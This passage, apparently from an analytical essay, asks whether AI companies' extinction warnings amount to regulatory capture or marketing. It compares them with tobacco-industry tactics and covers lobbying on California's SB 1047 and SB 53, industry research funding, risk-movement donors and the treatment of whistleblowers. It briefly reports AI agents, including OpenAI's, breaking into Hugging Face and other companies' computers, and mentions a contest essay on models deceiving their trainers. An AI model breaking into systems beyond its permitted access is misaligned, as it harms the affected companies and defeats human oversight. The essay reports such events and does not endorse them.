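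A split industry doesn't quite refute the capture theory, since rules that protect the leading companies would hurt those trailing them. Meta was giving its models away, so licensing threatened it more than it threatened OpenAI. Microsoft is harder to reconcile with the theory. By 2023 it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and stood to gain from anything that kept OpenAI ahead, yet Nadella played the danger down.

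### Distraction from present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, have another objection to talk of extinction, which is that AI companies already do harm by exploiting the workers who label their data, using other people's writing and art without permission, and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images. Gebru criticized the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies" for warning about rogue machines.

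Warnings of extinction could distract legislators, who have limited time and may spend it on superintelligence instead of problems such as biased hiring software. A future catastrophe also poses less legal risk to a company than a present harm, because there are no victims yet who could sue. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology companies, adds that warnings of catastrophe have narrowed the debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, and have encouraged American officials to treat AI development as an arms race with China. Both shifts draw attention away from who controls the technology and who pays for it.

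Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decisions, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the AI industry has reversed the tobacco industry's method. Cigarette companies asked for more research, he writes, whereas AI executives point to enormous future harms for which there is little evidence, so that present harms look small and only the makers of the systems seem able to control them. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes. The older method is still in use. In a 2026 court case over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against their products was too weak.

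Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In a September 2023 speech, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril also mentions the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Musk signed it and then launched an AI company the same year.

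Much of this evidence is weak, though the timing is suggestive. Tegmark's institute organised the pause letter, and the heads of the three frontier labs did not sign it. When the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, it kept the rules on discrimination and added duties for the makers of the most powerful general models. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement among the executives is unlikely. He thinks they noticed that the story worked and used it.

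Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction theory on the public. Their experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI and then measured what worried them. The headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. These results undercut the simplest form of the argument, though ministers and their staff may behave differently because they have limited time to divide between the two kinds of risk.

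Tegmark made the reverse complaint about the Seoul summit, that lobbying had distracted governments from extinction risk. Different companies may have pushed in different directions. But the charge of distraction is too easy to make if any change of subject counts as proof, so a critic needs evidence of what a particular company asked a particular official to do.

### Salesmanship

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings work as advertising. Investors have put vast sums into AI, and the bet pays off only if people believe the technology is extraordinary. Serazio argues that nothing could sound more powerful than a machine able to end civilization, and that such a machine "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both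 preparing to sell shares to the public. The technology critic Paris Marx made a similar case the month before in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), citing the press coverage that stories of rogue agents generate and the impression they make on investors.

Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, and says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. That makes his argument hard to refute but fairly mild. Tobacco executives chose a strategy and hid what they knew, whereas a frightened researcher such as Coxon who resigns has deceived nobody, even if the publicity happens to excite investors.

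There is also some evidence that warnings of extinction don't help sell AI. Customers want a tool that is powerful and obedient, and a company that warns of extinction is admitting that it may not be able to control its product. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The companies' own advertisements feature book clubs and children's fan letters. If the companies thought that warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, they would presumably have put some in their commercials.

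Altman's record points the same way, at least until 2024. He spoke most bluntly about extinction in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. By November 2023, with ChatGPT a worldwide success, he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei also turned to AI's potential benefits in a long essay that autumn. Lovely put this down to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. If he is right, investors preferred that these companies talk less about extinction.

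In 2026 the warnings grew louder again. The timing fits Serazio's account, because both companies were preparing to sell shares, but it also fits Amodei's own explanation. He says he spoke up because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July and because AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### What the labs have asked for

AI companies' conduct is a better test of this charge than their speeches. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences. This looked like the regulatory capture that Ng and Andreessen feared. But a week later Altman and two colleagues wrote that smaller companies and open-source projects should be exempt from such rules if their models were below a high capability threshold.

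OpenAI did not keep asking for licences. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have put binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of a model would be "disastrous". A company that wanted licences as a barrier against its rivals would have kept asking for them. The record better fits Baum's suspicion that a company may voice concern to look responsible while it resists actual rules. It also fits a company that changed its mind as it grew.

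The labs' requests of 2026 went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on safety can keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
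3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including ways to verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, whatever its rivals did. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed the proposals the same day.

Some critics of Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown objected that his own company, Anthropic, could benefit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the attack on commercial racing, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. If all the companies slow down together, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei's essay says that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He had also asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make certain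 agreements, so that the labs could hold some kinds of safety talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called this request "a ruse". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption.

Six days after the essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that competition keeps improving the product they pay for, so they get less for their money if the main rivals agree to improve it more slowly. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said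 AI "could kill us all" if such agreements controlled its safety, so he accepts the danger and also distrusts the companies. No ruling has turned up.

President Trump, who opposes the slowdown and has called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", identified a weakness in the charge that extinction warnings serve the industry. According to Huamani, he asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He exaggerated, but a slowdown would plainly cost the labs money, since they sell better models each year and have promised investors more of them.

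The idea also predates Anthropic and its lead. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of how Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser in 2017. Hedley suggested to the executives that AI labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body, to avoid an arms race. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise money and win. Amodei has therefore wanted something like this for nine years, and for most of that time it would have brought him no obvious profit.

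Anthropic's offer to let in evaluators is the part that least resembles the conduct of the cigarette companies, which were exposed by leaks and lawsuits. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had begun work. He also proposed legislation requiring them, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. The arrangement's value will depend on what the evaluators may publish when they find something embarrassing.

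The same essay shows why outsiders can't settle the question of motive. Amodei believes a careful company can shame or tempt its rivals into being careful, and that this works better if the careful company is ahead. This gives him a principled reason to stay in the lead, but someone motivated by greed would do nearly all the same things. He writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He has not proposed a slowdown that would let a rival overtake it, which would be a harder test.

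### What the public thinks

Polls give some idea of what the warnings have achieved. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed American adults at the end of September. It found that 3 percent had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 percent some, 29 percent not so much and 45 percent none at all. It also found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

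Other surveys had similar results. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". In October, two-thirds of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share who wanted more had risen six points since December 2025, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted more.

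Public distrust of AI companies predates the autumn's warnings and extends to the government. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

If warnings of extinction are meant to sell AI to the public, they are doing it poorly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The poll covered all adults, so it reveals little about investors, who are a different audience. Nor do the warnings seem to have distracted people from other dangers of AI. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. In Ortutay and Sanders's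 report, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, because a company that hopes to shape regulation needs the public to want it, and the public does. But such a company would also like people to trust it to help write the rules, and Navigator Research found that Americans would rather leave regulation to independent experts outside both the government and the industry. That preference may have little influence once a bill reaches a committee, where lobbyists know details that most voters don't. Widespread doubt about the government's competence could also help companies that offer to supervise themselves.

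None of these polls shows that the executives' warnings caused the alarm. Most of the polls came within weeks of Coxon's resignation and the news that AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, which would have frightened people whatever Amodei wrote. Still, the tobacco companies wanted customers to feel reassured and legislators to feel no urgency. If the labs' warnings are a campaign, it has coincided with public distrust of the labs and support for regulating them even if that slows progress.

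## Research money, lobbying and the treatment of insiders

### Company money in universities

A company's payments are easier to trace than its executives' beliefs. In 1986 the tobacco industry's research committee boasted that it had given more than $130 million to independent scientists, who had published nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how the committee chose them. Lawyers usually made the decisions, and they rejected any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. They looked for projects that might find another cause of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco and health, but it still helped the industry. Jurors in a 1990 trial in Mississippi, for example, saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the committee had supported.

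In "The Grey Hoodie Project", Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School examined whether Big Tech had a similar reach. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. They listed 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for funding from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They could determine whether 149 of the professors had received such funding, and 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Counting graduate fellowships and past jobs raised the share to 84 percent. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the two shares were 58 and 97 percent.

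The 97 percent figure is less solid than it looks. It represents 32 of 33 professors and excludes another 16 whose history the Abdallas could not establish. A single internship was enough to count a professor as having ties, but ruling ties out required a full CV, so the excluded professors probably had fewer ties. Even if none of them had any, the share would still be 65 percent. Professors who worked on AI in general were as likely as the ethicists to have had direct funding, so the companies do not seem to have singled out people who study harms.

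The Abdallas also looked for signs that companies steer what scientists say. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its own researchers to "strike a positive tone". From 2015 to 2019, every ethics workshop but one at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an organiser with present or past ties to Big Tech. The exception, a workshop on finance, featured four heads of AI from big banks. But the Abdallas do not claim that the companies meant to distort research, because nobody has internal documents like those that litigation produced from tobacco companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) goes further, arguing that industry manipulation of research on information technology is "already well underway".

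The Grey Hoodie study has a more basic limit as evidence about extinction risk. It covers research on AI ethics, much of it about fairness and bias, and counts payments without comparing what paid and unpaid researchers concluded. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero made that comparison for tobacco, using 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the articles by authors with industry ties, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the rest. No such study of extinction risk has turned up. The limited evidence available points the other way. In the 2025 interviews, academics were more skeptical of explosive progress than lab staff were, and Hinton spent ten years at Google before he left to warn people.

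Companies also shape the field by employing most of its people and owning most of its computers. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies built 96 percent of the largest models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. Their image-recognition models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones, which roughly indicates the gap in computing power.

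Companies have continued to make most notable AI models since then. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies made 87 and universities made one. The movement of talent into industry has eased a little. According to Stanford HAI, 63 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, but all the growth in the number of new PhDs since 2022 went to academia. Universities also still get most of their research money from outside industry. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked at papers from ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. About 10 percent of the papers acknowledged industry funding, though the share that received it may be higher, and 51 percent acknowledged public or non-profit funding.

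AI companies' control of their models probably matters more than the grants. Wynder's team could study the harms of tobacco using mice and cigarettes that anyone could buy. Outside scientists cannot test a model that a company has not released, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models of 2025. AI companies can therefore conceal what they know more easily than cigarette makers could, but that is not evidence that they have done so.

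### The money behind the warnings

Google once dismissed a critical report on its payments to academics because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group that wrote it. The Abdallas find this ironic, because Google was accepting their argument that money warps research. If that argument is sound, it also applies to people who warn of extinction, since they have funders too.

The largest patron is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Brownell (2023) reported in *Doom, Inc* that it was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate and had funded the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor and helped to found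 the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark. The institute has received money from Musk, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it other cryptocurrency, which the institute valued at about $665 million.

Some of these donors also have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who donated to the same causes, invested about $500 million in Anthropic through his companies in 2022. His donations ended when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and went to work there in 2025. So some of the people who paid for warnings about AI stood to gain if Anthropic did well. They probably did not start for that reason, since Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were funding work on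 AI risk years before Anthropic existed.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture, has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction risk and argues that a few effective altruist donors have given them more than $1 billion. She calls the result a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, called it the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and blamed it for public distrust of AI. Sacks's evidence, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to prove much. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential but also "poses some unprecedented risks", and that it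 supports nonpartisan work on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about.

The charge that the warnings are organised is fairer than Sacks's use of it. In May 2023 Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, got an email from Tegmark with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei", asking him to sign the extinction statement. He declined, and told Brownell that "something was off about this one". Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, called the open letters "a concerted effort" to shift opinion. The Future of Life Institute replied that it shared the statement's goal, had taken no money from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective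 altruism.

Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that having so much of this money available had probably influenced what junior academics choose to study. This applies the Abdallas' argument to the other side, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has shown that the grants changed anyone's conclusions. Open Philanthropy also publishes its grants and will pay for arguments against its own concerns, which the tobacco lawyers would not have done. In 2023 it held an essay contest on AI risk in which one prize went to an argument that machines are less than 1 percent likely to deceive their trainers about their goals by default.

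### The fight over SB 1047

The doubt that the tobacco industry spread did its damage by delaying laws. The closest test for AI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed both houses that August. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The bill's definition of that term includes mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to infrastructure, but does not mention extinction.

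Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told The Nation (2024) that the predicted stifling of progress would "fail to materialize". The bill's opponents included much of Big Tech, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, LeCun, Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to Fortune (2024). Several congressional Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

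The bill's text contradicts some of its opponents' claims. Y Combinator warned that "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so they could face jail, but only for knowingly lying under oath. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* was closer to the truth, warning of jail for "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities. The final version dropped perjury altogether. For a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, it set a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power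 cost $100 million, the penalty would be up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat.

Another common claim was that the bill would burden start-ups. The bill covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, or if somebody spent more than $10 million modifying such a model. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill applied to modified models whatever the training cost, which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls a misreading. Start-ups had a reason to worry before Wiener added the cost threshold, because early drafts relied on computing power alone, and computing gets cheaper. The bill could also have hurt them indirectly, because many build on open models that Meta or others might have stopped releasing.

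The opponents' strongest argument concerned open models. Li said that the required "kill switch" would put an end to them, since a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Brookings found the wording ambiguous until the last amendments, which limited the shutdown requirement to models the developer controls. A company that released a dangerous model openly might still have failed the bill's standard of reasonable care, because people can cheaply remove the safeguards from such models. Li exaggerated, but the bill did put a real burden on the open models that LeCun champions.

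The frontier labs, which warn of extinction, gave the bill little support. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for an amendment that stopped the state from suing until harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings thinks this change made the bill much less protective. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Most of the companies argued that the bill would harm the industry. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta said it would "deter AI innovation", and Google said it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Doubt about the danger came more from politicians and investors. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote with colleagues that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado of Andreessen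 Horowitz wanted no new rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) set Lofgren's letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and ask readers to guess which is which. The three are hard to tell apart, but the resemblance proves less than it seems to. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reported on smoking, so the demand for more evidence ignored existing evidence, whereas Lofgren's statement was broadly true in 2024. They are more persuasive when they argue that waiting for evidence makes little sense if no law requires companies to produce it, as SB 1047 would have. They also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy, including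 Meta's vice president for AI research, had company ties that the article did not list.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them. He said it might therefore miss dangerous small models and give the public false confidence. He also wanted rules "rooted in science and fact", which slightly resembles the argument about evidence, but he did not deny the danger.

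### SB 53 and the elections of 2026

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Li for advice. Their June 2025 report used the tobacco industry as a case study in why companies should have to disclose what they know about their products. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on their advice, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require audits or impose a general duty of reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules, and Andreessen Horowitz objected to states regulating the subject at all.

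Both sides put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single light-touch national standard to replace state laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main donors were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife. Meta prepared to spend about $65 million through its own committees, mostly on state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. By then, the opponents of state regulation had several times as much money as the other side.

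Very little of this money went towards casting doubt on science. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law there and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the immigration authorities. Cigarette makers needed to persuade voters that the evidence was uncertain, whereas an AI company can oppose a candidate without mentioning AI. Brockman's part in this also complicates any simple account of the industry. He is president of OpenAI, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement, yet he helped to pay for a campaign against state safety laws. Baum's suspicion fits this better than the tobacco strategy does, as it did with OpenAI's earlier lobbying.

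### What happens to people who speak up

Brown & Williamson fired Jeffrey Wigand in 1993. When it suspected him of talking, it threatened his severance pay and his family's health insurance until he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. After he spoke to CBS, the network held back the interview for fear of a lawsuit, and investigators for the company compiled a 500-page dossier on his private life. The company dropped its suit against him only in 1997, as part of a settlement between the industry and the states.

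OpenAI used a similar threat. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company and could not mention that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused, although he believed it would cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms, but Piper then published company documents that contained them and had his signature. Within days OpenAI withdrew the terms and released most former employees from their promises. It said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Anthropic admitted in July that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism, and said it would not enforce them.

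On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter. It pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks from AI are not yet illegal, and it asked companies for four commitments:

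1. They will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that employees have earned.
2. They will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They will let current and former employees discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

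No company accepted the whole list, but part of it has become law. SB 1047 would have protected any employee who warned the state of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers working on such risks. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her job may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

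Other incidents look worse for OpenAI. In 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for what it called a leak. He says that the document involved was harmless and that he was already in trouble for warning the board about poor security. OpenAI denies that it fired him over the warning. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed Encode, a small non-profit campaigning for SB 53, for its private messages about the bill. OpenAI said that it was trying to find out whether Musk, who was suing it, had funded its critics. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said that he was possibly risking his whole career by doing so.

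In 2026 some people spoke out publicly as they left AI companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a public letter saying that the world was "in peril". Two days later Zoë Hitzig explained in *The New York Times* that she had quit OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Coxon's warning about extinction followed in September. No lawsuit against any of them has turned up. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic, whereas a Brown & Williamson scientist who publicly supported Wigand would soon have lost his job.

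Wigand could also reveal something his employer denied, whereas Coxon described a danger that Anthropic's chief executive writes essays about. Nearly all the evidence of pressure on insiders comes from companies that admit the risk of extinction, above all OpenAI. No similar case has turned up at Meta or Nvidia, whose leaders dismiss the risk. That may be because those companies treat dissenters better, or because few people who fear extinction take jobs there.
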